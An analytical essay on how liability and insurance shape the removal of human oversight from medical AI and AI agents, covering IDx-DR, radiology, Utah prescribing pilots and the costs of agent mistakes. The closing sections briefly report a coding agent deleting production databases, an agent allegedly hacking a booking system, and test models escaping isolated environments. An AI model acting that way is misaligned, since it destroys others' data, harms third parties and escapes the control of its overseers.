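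*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care practices. The staff who ran it had never photographed an eye and had four hours' training. For comparison, a specialist reading centre diagnosed the patients using better images and three-dimensional scans. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. If 240 in every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, roughly the proportion in the trial, the software would catch about 209, miss 31 and send 71 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

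Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the trial was hard to rig because the company discussed the targets with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance and the readers didn't know the software's answers. Even if the software had been wrong about all forty patients who had no reading from the centre, it would still have caught 80.7% of cases. In the trial, it also flagged everyone with the most advanced form of the disease. Ophthalmologists using the ordinary examination method caught between 33% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that the paper cites.

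The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time in any field of medicine that it had let software make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have never had a retinopathy diagnosis, and only one model of camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary. The software looks only for retinopathy, and in the trial it gave a negative result to six people who had a possible sign of glaucoma. The patient's own doctor still receives the result and arranges the referral, so the software replaces the specialist who would have read the photographs.

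### The maker's indemnity

Digital Diagnostics, as the company is now called, supplies a product liability policy and an indemnity with the software, according to Deena Mousa in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. If a clinic uses IDx-DR exactly as its FDA label directs, the company reimburses it for damages from a wrong reading. Imaging Technology News reported that the company had bought insurance to cover injured patients. Digital Diagnostics advertises the indemnity in its sales brochure, which suggests that it expects clinics to care about this protection.

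Abràmoff explained the reasoning on *Malfunction, Malpractice?*, a podcast from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. He argued that doctors use the software because they aren't comfortable reading retinas themselves, so it would make little sense to blame them for its reading. A doctor who ignored a positive result and didn't refer the patient would still be responsible for that decision. No court had tested the arrangement when he spoke.

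Without the indemnity, the delay described in the first section would be likely here. A medical practice that sends patients to an eye specialist pays little if the specialist misses something, because the specialist has separate insurance. If the practice tests patients with software instead, it has in effect made the diagnosis itself and is an obvious defendant, so its share of losses would rise. The indemnity reduces that share, and if liability had been the main obstacle, sales should have risen sharply.

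Use of these devices grew slowly. About 20 organisations were using IDx-DR around 2019, according to Robeznieks in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*. By 2026 its maker reported that more than 1,000 clinics used it, a figure repeated in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But a study of American patient records from 2019 to 2023 found that AI did only 2.2% of the eye imaging for diabetic retinopathy, according to Optometry Today's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024).

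Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted 14,133 paid uses of medical AI among 16 million privately insured adults between 2018 and 2023. Three-quarters were for software that analyses heart scans, so fewer than 3,600 were for eye screening. Claims omit any screening that a clinic didn't bill for, and neither count covers the past three years.

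The researchers in Optometry Today's report blamed cost, lack of awareness, trouble connecting the software to clinics' systems, and the need for FDA approval of each camera. Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022) also emphasise money. In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, they argue that payment greatly influences whether clinics adopt AI, and they mention liability only in passing. Abràmoff's company gains from higher payments, but the figures support the argument. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives Medicare's national payment as $45.75 a screening, and Robeznieks put the cost of an IDx-DR screening at $30 to $50. If that cost is still about right, a clinic that buys a camera and trains its staff may make no profit.

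So accepting liability was not enough. It may still have been necessary, since clinics might have bought even less without it. Comparing IDx-DR with its two FDA-cleared rivals, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, could help settle this. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability exceptional, so the rivals probably promise less. But clinics bill for all three under the same code, and the claims data don't show which one they used.

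The slow uptake matters because patients who aren't offered the software often get no eye test. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* cites a trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

### Human graders in England and Scotland

Britain is a useful comparison because who pays varies less there. England's National Health Service (NHS) screens 2.2 million people with diabetes a year, and up to three trained people grade each patient's photographs. Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight AI systems on 201,438 of these screenings. The systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most dangerous cases, while the first human grader caught 96.4%. The best system would have reduced the number of screenings that people had to grade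 by 77%, and the worst by only 26%.

Scotland adopted automated triage software in 2011, but England has still not introduced it widely. The health service bears the cost of a missed case in both countries, so liability doesn't explain a gap of fifteen years. Capability doesn't easily explain it either, since Scotland's early software was surely worse than what England has been testing. The two public bodies probably just disagreed about how much evidence they needed. British researchers have also mostly tested the software as a first filter, with people grading every positive result, so even a successful introduction would remove only some of the graders.

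### Why radiologists still sign

American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Radiology looks easier to automate than driving because the images are digital and the work is repetitive. Such high salaries also give employers a strong reason to remove radiologists, so a prediction based on wages alone would be wrong.

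Mousa gives three explanations in Works in Progress. The first is that software performs worse in hospitals than in tests. A model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images it wasn't trained on. Of the models that reported their test sites in 2024, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

Adding a doctor doesn't always fix this. By 2010, radiologists were reading about 74% of American mammograms with an earlier generation of software. Clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using such software found barely half of the cancers in a set of images, while others reading the same images unaided found 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the image showed no cancer.

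The second explanation is regulation and insurance. The FDA has one route for assistive software, which needs a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, and another for autonomous software, which doesn't. Makers of assistive software only have to show that it matches products already on sale, while makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject blurred or unusual images, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. In 2022 the American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* reported that the FDA had cleared no diagnostic radiology software for use without a doctor.

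The maker chooses which route to apply for, just as a carmaker chooses whether to sell a car that lets its driver look away. The assistive route is cheaper and leaves most of the liability with the doctor. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the law professor Brian Sheppard says that software companies typically have little exposure in malpractice cases. Rishi Seth, a radiologist and executive at the AI company Rad AI, writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Makers therefore have both regulatory and liability reasons to keep the doctor, so the lack of autonomous products doesn't show which matters more.

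Mousa's third explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The sample included people who teach or carry out procedures, so the figure is probably too low for someone who mainly reads scans. Radiologists' other work is a better explanation for why hospitals still employ them than for why each scan needs a signature. A hospital could let software report the simple scans and give its radiologists more time for their other work.

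### What malpractice insurers exclude

Insurers provide the most direct evidence that liability keeps the radiologist in place. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, with wording such as "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". A hospital with that clause would pay the whole cost of a mistake by software working alone, but its insurer would pay if a radiologist had signed the same report. Removing the radiologist would therefore increase the deployer's share of the cost, which is the condition for the weak claim to hold.

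Mousa doesn't name the insurer behind that wording, so it is hard to judge how common the clause is. Mousa does name Berkley, whose "Absolute AI Exclusion" form excludes claims over any use of AI, according to lawyers. They say it is designed for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. If a hospital's cover included this exclusion, a radiologist who used AI would be uninsured too. Such a clause discourages a hospital from using AI at all but gives it no reason to have a doctor work alongside it.

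Insurers worry about software because its mistakes can happen everywhere at once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If doctors make the decisions and the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $40 million. If all the hospitals instead run the same program, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes a claim at every hospital, the expected cost is still $10 million, but a year with the fault costs $1 billion. An insurer would charge more for the second risk or refuse to cover it, even though the software is no more dangerous on average than the doctors. Liability can therefore delay the removal of doctors even when everyone has judged the software's safety correctly.

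But Digital Diagnostics did find insurance. Its device checks only for retinopathy in a narrow group of patients, and people whose disease it misses usually have time for another test. Insurers may be refusing to cover broad or dangerous uses of AI while accepting narrow, less dangerous ones. That pattern would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary judgement about capability.

### Newer evidence on capability

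Mousa's account of disappointing performance is somewhat dated. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *The Lancet*, radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI did not increase false alarms, and interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is much better than the record of the software American clinics used in 2010. But the AI mostly replaced the second reader, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that AI alone has caught fewer cancers than even a single radiologist.

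Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) comes closer to comparing software working alone with doctors. Its system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could look things up, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients don't give misleading answers or need physical exams, so the study doesn't establish that the system could run a clinic. But the results make it harder to argue that software still can't handle diagnosis itself.

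### Normal chest X-rays and harmless moles

European regulators have let software do more on its own. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) mentions ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit got approved in the European Union in 2022. ChestLink reports chest X-rays that it rates as clearly normal and leaves the others to radiologists. Some hospitals in England assess suspected skin cancers with DERM, a system that can rule out cancer without a dermatologist.

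Liability gives an English hospital little reason to keep the dermatologist. The hospital owes its patients a duty it can't delegate, so in the UK taskforce's view it would probably pay for a melanoma missed by either the dermatologist or the device. A state-run scheme also covers negligence claims against NHS hospitals.

Oxipit is in a different position because the law is about to change. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient whose tumour ChestLink missed would find it easier to claim from the maker than under the old directive, which didn't clearly treat software as a product. If makers of autonomous systems start to withdraw them or add a doctor's signature, that would be good evidence for the liability explanation, because the new law doesn't change what the software can do.

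### How mock jurors blame the radiologist

Saenz and colleagues describe a legal analysis that predicts how AI advice affects a doctor's own liability. Of the eight situations it considers, only two carry a serious risk for the doctor. In one, the software correctly recommends standard practice and the doctor ignores the advice. In the other, the software wrongly recommends departing from standard practice and the doctor follows that advice, though mock jurors often forgave this. On this reasoning, the legally safest course for a doctor is to do what the software recommends.

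Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested part of this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read that no AI was involved, some that AI had also missed the problem, and some that AI had spotted it. Two other groups also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

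AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by a company that sells such software, gives these percentages of people who held the radiologist liable:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | – |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right, unless they knew that the AI often raised false alarms.

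In the second experiment, published in Nature Health in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people the brain bleed case and varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC reports that 74.7% sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9% after the double reading. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though with samples this size its true value could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

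These people answered alone, online, after reading a short description. A real jury hears experts from both sides and has to agree on a verdict, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

The experiments still suggest an unhealthy incentive to agree with the software. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that radiologists are under pressure to do so because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A radiologist who always agreed with the software would be close to a moral crumple zone, adding nothing to its accuracy but still being the person to sue when both were wrong. Radiologists usually carry their own malpractice insurance, so they also fit the first section's prediction about separately insured professionals.

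Neither experiment included a hospital that let the software read the scan alone. To learn whether liability discourages hospitals from removing radiologists, researchers would have to compare jurors' reactions to such a hospital with their reactions to the hospitals in the experiments.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets AI prescribe medicines in supervised trials. During a trial, the state's AI policy office can suspend some rules for a company, including the requirement that a licensed professional issue the prescription. Doctronic ran the first trial, with a system that renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for people with chronic conditions. In a second pilot, which began in October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software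 can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

Nolla's doctors step back on a fixed schedule. The last column of the table is a calculation of how much each stage can prove.

| Patients | What a doctor does | If no errors occur by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | Error rate probably below 3% |
| 101–500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | Error rate probably below 0.6% |
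| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | The limit falls slowly |

Removal happens at the 101st patient, when prescriptions start to go out before any doctor has seen them. The schedule is a test of capability, though a modest one. It depends on how many patients the software has treated, not on who would pay for a bad prescription. A 3% error rate might be tolerable for acne cream, where the likely harm is a rash, but not for a blood thinner.

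Doctronic's pilot started with a similar rule. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors, that would put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%. Renewing a prescription is a smaller decision than starting one, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient has already taken it.

Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself, so at least one insurer will cover software that makes medical decisions with no doctor involved, despite the exclusions in radiology. The insurance may have reassured the state, but Doctronic couldn't have put the system into service until the state lifted a veto.

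Doctors have an interest in both who is liable for autonomous AI and whether a doctor must oversee it. Abràmoff and colleagues note that the American Medical Association (AMA) already had a policy that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its performance. In June 2026 the AMA called for "meaningful physician oversight" wherever AI supports a clinical decision. The first policy would make it cheaper for doctors to let the machine work alone, but the second would prevent them from doing so. If legislators follow the second, who is liable will matter much less.

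### Sedasys, the sedation machine

Johnson & Johnson tried to replace anaesthetists with a much simpler machine, Sedasys, which gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored their breathing, blood oxygen and heart, and every so often prompted them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If they responded slowly or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the drug. A nurse and the doctor doing the examination stayed in the room, but an anaesthetist didn't have to be there.

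*Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues, 2011) tested the Sedasys machine in a trial of 1,000 patients. Those sedated by Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by the examining doctor's team. The study didn't compare the machine with the person it was meant to replace, an anaesthetist giving propofol.

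The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only for healthy adults and only with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Anaesthetists had campaigned against it. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales.

Liability could have contributed to the poor sales. An anaesthetist's insurer normally pays for the anaesthetist's mistakes, so without an anaesthetist, the examining doctor, the hospital and Johnson & Johnson would each have had more to fear from a lawsuit. A simpler explanation is that the hospital would have paid for the machine while the patient's health insurer kept the saving. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost up to $2,000. But American health insurers usually pay the anaesthetist's bill separately, so in the first section's model, *w* was close to zero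 for the hospital, the firm that had to decide. The machine also sedated patients only lightly, when many doctors and patients had come to prefer deeper sedation.

### Legal immunity for using a defibrillator

American legislators came very close to testing the liability explanation with their laws on automated defibrillators. These machines analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determine whether an electric shock could help, replacing the doctor or paramedic who used to interpret the rhythm. The user only has to attach two pads and, on most models, press a button.

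By about 2001, every US state had passed a law protecting lay people from liability if they used an automated external defibrillator in good faith, and Congress had added federal protection in 2000. The protection generally doesn't cover gross negligence, and owners may lose it if they fail to maintain the device. For most bystanders, the expected cost of being sued fell to almost nothing.

Defibrillators worked well enough for volunteers to use them without a doctor. In a large trial published in 2004, volunteers in some public places learned only chest compressions and rescue breathing, while volunteers in others also had defibrillators. Thirty people survived a cardiac arrest in the places with defibrillators, compared with 15 in the places without them.

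Yet several years after the immunity laws, people still rarely used defibrillators. Weisfeldt and colleagues (2010) studied 13,769 cardiac arrests outside hospitals in parts of the United States and Canada, mostly in 2006 and 2007. In 289 of them, or 2.1%, somebody applied a defibrillator before the ambulance arrived, and many of those who did were police officers or health workers. The study has no figure from before the laws, so use may have risen from an even lower level, but immunity wasn't enough to make it common. Most cardiac arrests happen at home, where defibrillators are rare, and a bystander in a public place may not know where to find one.

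Japan allowed lay people to use defibrillators in 2004, and the number in public places grew from about 10,000 to 88,000 within a few years. Kitamura and colleagues (2010) studied people who collapsed in front of a witness with a heart rhythm that a shock can treat. The proportion who received a shock from a public defibrillator rose from 1.2% in 2005 to 6.2% in 2007. Lay use was legal throughout that period, so the growing number of machines is a more likely cause of the increase than the legal change.

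## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions over many steps. A coding agent asked to fix a fault in a website may read the program, rewrite part of it, test the result and release it. It can ask a person to approve each risky step or carry on alone. Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of a proposed American law, includes "minimal human oversight" in the definition of an agent. An agent's human operator has been removed when the agent takes risky steps in ordinary work without asking anyone.

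Most of the machines in the earlier sections can injure people. An AI agent is more likely to lose somebody's data or money, and the law protects people much less against those losses than against injuries.

### One deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases (the ones a live service runs on) at PocketOS Software, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). A hypothetical example of the same kind can show who pays for such a loss.

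A firm runs booking software for 40 hotels. One of its engineers asks a coding agent to clean up a test system, and the agent deletes the live database instead. The firm spends $200,000 rebuilding it, and the hotels lose $800,000 in bookings. The firm's contract limits what it owes the hotels to a year's fees, or $100,000. The contract with the agent's developer also limits what the developer owes the firm to a year's fees, or $20,000. The firm's insurance covers customers' claims above the first $20,000.

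| Who | Loss borne | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer (user) | $0 | Employers rarely recover such losses from staff |
| The firm (deployer) | $200,000 | Rebuilding, plus the first $20,000 of the hotels' claims, minus $20,000 from the developer |
| The firm's insurer | $80,000 | The rest of the hotels' claims |
| The developer | $20,000 | The limit in its contract |
| The hotels (victims) | $700,000 | Everything above the limit in their contract |

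The hotels had no say in how the firm used the agent, but they bear 70% of the loss, mostly because of the contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that developers normally sell software "as-is" and disclaim all liability for it. A developer with those terms would not pay even the $20,000. Makers of physical products also used to disclaim all liability, until courts stopped enforcing their disclaimers in the mid-20th century.

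Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warns that contract terms "do not bind consumers or regulators" and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

If the agent had asked before deleting the database, and the engineer had carelessly said yes, the firm would still owe the hotels $100,000. It promised to look after their bookings, and it breaks that promise whether a person or a program deletes them. The developer would be better off, because it could blame the engineer. Human approval of an agent's actions therefore protects the developer more than the deployer.

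The deployer could even gain by removing human approval if the victim has no contract with it. The firm is liable if its engineer carelessly approves something harmful. But if nobody approved it, on the UK taskforce's reasoning the victim has to show that the firm itself was careless, perhaps by letting the agent work unattended. American law seems to have the same gap. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, quotes Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, who says that an AI system "lacks capacity" to be an agent in the legal sense, so the rule that makes companies liable for their human agents doesn't apply directly.

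### Suing the developer

The hotels have no contract with the developer, so they would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

To win a negligence claim, victims would have to show that the developer was careless in designing, testing or releasing the agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its developers strictly liable under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Without strict liability, victims would have to prove carelessness even though the industry hasn't settled what careful testing involves.

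*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common claim that an agent's unpredictability defeats the legal requirement of causation. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Perhaps nobody predicted that this agent would confuse a test system with a live one, but after the deletion at PocketOS a developer could hardly call the loss of a database unforeseeable. Anat Lior of Drexel University says, also in Axios, that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened without examining the software, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The inference is weaker for the hotels, because a deleted database suggests only that somebody was careless, and that could have been the firm, which gave the agent the power to delete it.

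A bigger obstacle is that American and English courts often refuse to award strangers negligence damages for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't follow from an injury or damage to property. Lost bookings are purely financial losses unless a court treats the database itself as property.

Product liability has the same limit, and it is uncertain whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. That case concerned a death, so it doesn't help a business that lost money.

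### A refund in Canada and a defence barred in California

The best-known ruling on AI and financial loss, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved only about C$650 in damages. Jake Moffatt had bought tickets after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

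Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because the law makes an exception for a customer who reasonably relies on a company's careless statement. The hotels didn't rely on any such statement from the developer. The chatbot in Moffatt's case only gave information, and the small-claims tribunal that decided the case doesn't bind other courts.

Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability for what their agents do, especially after a major accident. This is compatible with Calo's forecast because it concerns the companies that deploy agents, while Calo's concerns the companies that develop them. If both are right, deployers will pay for more losses, and developers will mostly pay only when someone proves they were careless.

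California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the type of argument Air Canada made. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to every kind of harm, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The website Humanoid Liability lists defences that remain available, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that the victim was partly at fault, and that the defendant took ordinary care. AB 316 therefore only partly protects strangers when a company drops human approval, because they must still prove that the company was careless.

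### What Europe covers and what it dropped

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will cover software sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects even if they were careful. A company can't use a contract to avoid this liability.

But the directive compensates only people, not businesses, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, but the hotels could claim nothing under the directive for wiped bookings, because that data belongs to businesses. A person whose agent sent their savings to the wrong account would also have no claim under it, since that loss is purely financial. The directive therefore excludes much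 of the damage that agents are likely to do at work.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of this. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. It would not have made anyone strictly liable, but it could have applied to financial losses wherever national negligence law did. The Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor has been proposed. Recent incidents with agents have revived calls for one. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

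### Lawsuits in place of new rules

In the United States, the Trump administration wants to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 October a White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it didn't specify what would happen if they failed to.

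In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bloomberg reports that lawyers doubt existing law can handle losses caused by AI agents. They say few precedents establish who owes damages when an agent goes rogue or how careful companies must be. Both the developer and the user shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says it is "unsettled" whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

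Hacking is a particular problem because the main American law against it requires proof of intent. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another customer's place. The user wanted a place in the class, the developer didn't know about the gym, and software can't have intent in the legal sense. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent could commit what would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

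Weil's warning applies best to actions nobody expected. Companies that knowingly send an agent where it isn't welcome already face legal trouble. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. PYMNTS reports that the case is on appeal.

Several incidents in 2026 fit Weil's description more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing had got out of isolated environments. In these cases the developer was also the deployer, so it had no customer to blame and no contract with the outsiders its model might harm. Those victims can easily identify whom to sue, but they may still have to prove carelessness. After one incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

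The administration prefers to rely on liability, but it also wants to limit it. A White House framework for national AI legislation advises states not to make developers pay when other people use their models to break the law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* This advice wouldn't cover an agent acting against its user's wishes. But most American liability law is state law, so the administration is relying on state courts while asking states to restrict what victims can claim.

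Congress is considering several bills that differ mainly in who would pay and whether the victim would have to prove carelessness.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It also covers companies that operate agents and includes criminal penalties (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making developers pay even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

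Another approach is to extend product liability. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). A broader Senate bill described by Mondaq would treat a deployer who substantially modifies a product as its developer. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, either could have to pay the victim in full and then recover the other's share, known as joint and several liability. The bill would also stop companies from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

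The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead protect developers. VentureBeat explains that a developer would have to publish information about its training data, evaluation methods and known failures, and would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or let its documents go out of date. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable to their clients.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds a third option to liability and immunity: a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

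These proposals reflect a disagreement about what courts can judge. Under negligence law, a court has to decide how much testing was enough. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the law's most flexible way to handle AI. Supporters of strict liability would rather have the developer weigh the cost of more testing against the accidents it would prevent, since the developer knows far more than a court. But the developer weighs them correctly only if it can't make someone else pay for the accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has therefore drafted a strict liability bill that would void any contract requiring others to indemnify a frontier developer.

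### Losses with no attacker

Companies buy cyber insurance mainly against hackers, and these policies often define what counts as an attack. The firm in the example gave its agent legitimate access, so no outsider broke in. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that insurers are now working out whether an autonomous system fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does. Until they revise the wording, a firm's cyber policy may not pay if its agent deletes customers' data.

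Some insurers have excluded losses caused by AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wordings published a form that lets insurers exclude injury, property damage and "advertising injury" caused by generative AI from general business policies. Advertising injury includes defamation, so the exclusion matters for claims like the one brought by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false AI-written statements. It matters less when an AI agent deletes a database, because standard general liability policies don't count data as property. A technology firm would instead claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in its professional work.

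*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes insurers such as CFC adding explicit AI cover to existing policies. It also reports an estimate by AIUC, which certifies and insures agents, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies never designed for them. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes it. AIUC benefits if insurers and their customers worry about this exposure, but researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write its report.

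Silent cover gives a firm little reason to keep human approval. An insurer that never asked about agents can't charge more when they work unattended, so the firm keeps what it saves on staff and the insurer pays for some of the extra accidents.

The specialist insurer AIUC combines certification with insurance, so it can make testing a condition of cover. An insurer could also require a person to approve an agent's deletions or large payments, much as some hospital policies cover only scans that a doctor has reviewed. The broker Willis found that during 2025 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either excluding it outright or including explicit "warranties". In insurance, a warranty is usually a customer's promise about how it will run its business, and a promise of human approval would be a natural one to include. Insurers seldom publish their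 terms, so it is hard to tell how many policies for agents require human approval.

### What each rule would do to human approval

With a task in place of a trip, the first section's model gives a prediction for each rule. Suppose the booking firm spends $2 of staff time per task approving an agent's actions. Even with approval, the agent destroys a database twice in every million tasks, at a total cost of $1 million each time. Accidents then cost an average of $2 a task, which brings the combined cost to all parties to $4 a task. Dropping approval lowers that combined cost once the agent working alone causes fewer than four such losses per million tasks.

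The last column of the table shows when the firm would drop approval. A figure above 4 means it would do so too early, and a figure below 4 means too late. Where the developer charges more for unattended use, the shares combine the firm's and the developer's, because the price makes the firm take account of both.

| Rule | Share with approval | Share without | Firm drops approval below this many losses per million tasks |
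|---|---|---|---|
| Present contracts | 20% | 20% | 12 |
| Deployer pays for everything | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Developer compensates the hotels and charges more for unattended use | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Developer compensates the hotels and charges everyone the same | 18% | 18% | 13 |
| Developer compensates the hotels only if nobody approved the action, and charges more for unattended use | 22% | 100% | 2.4 |
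| Liability shield for the developer | 22% | 22% | 11 |
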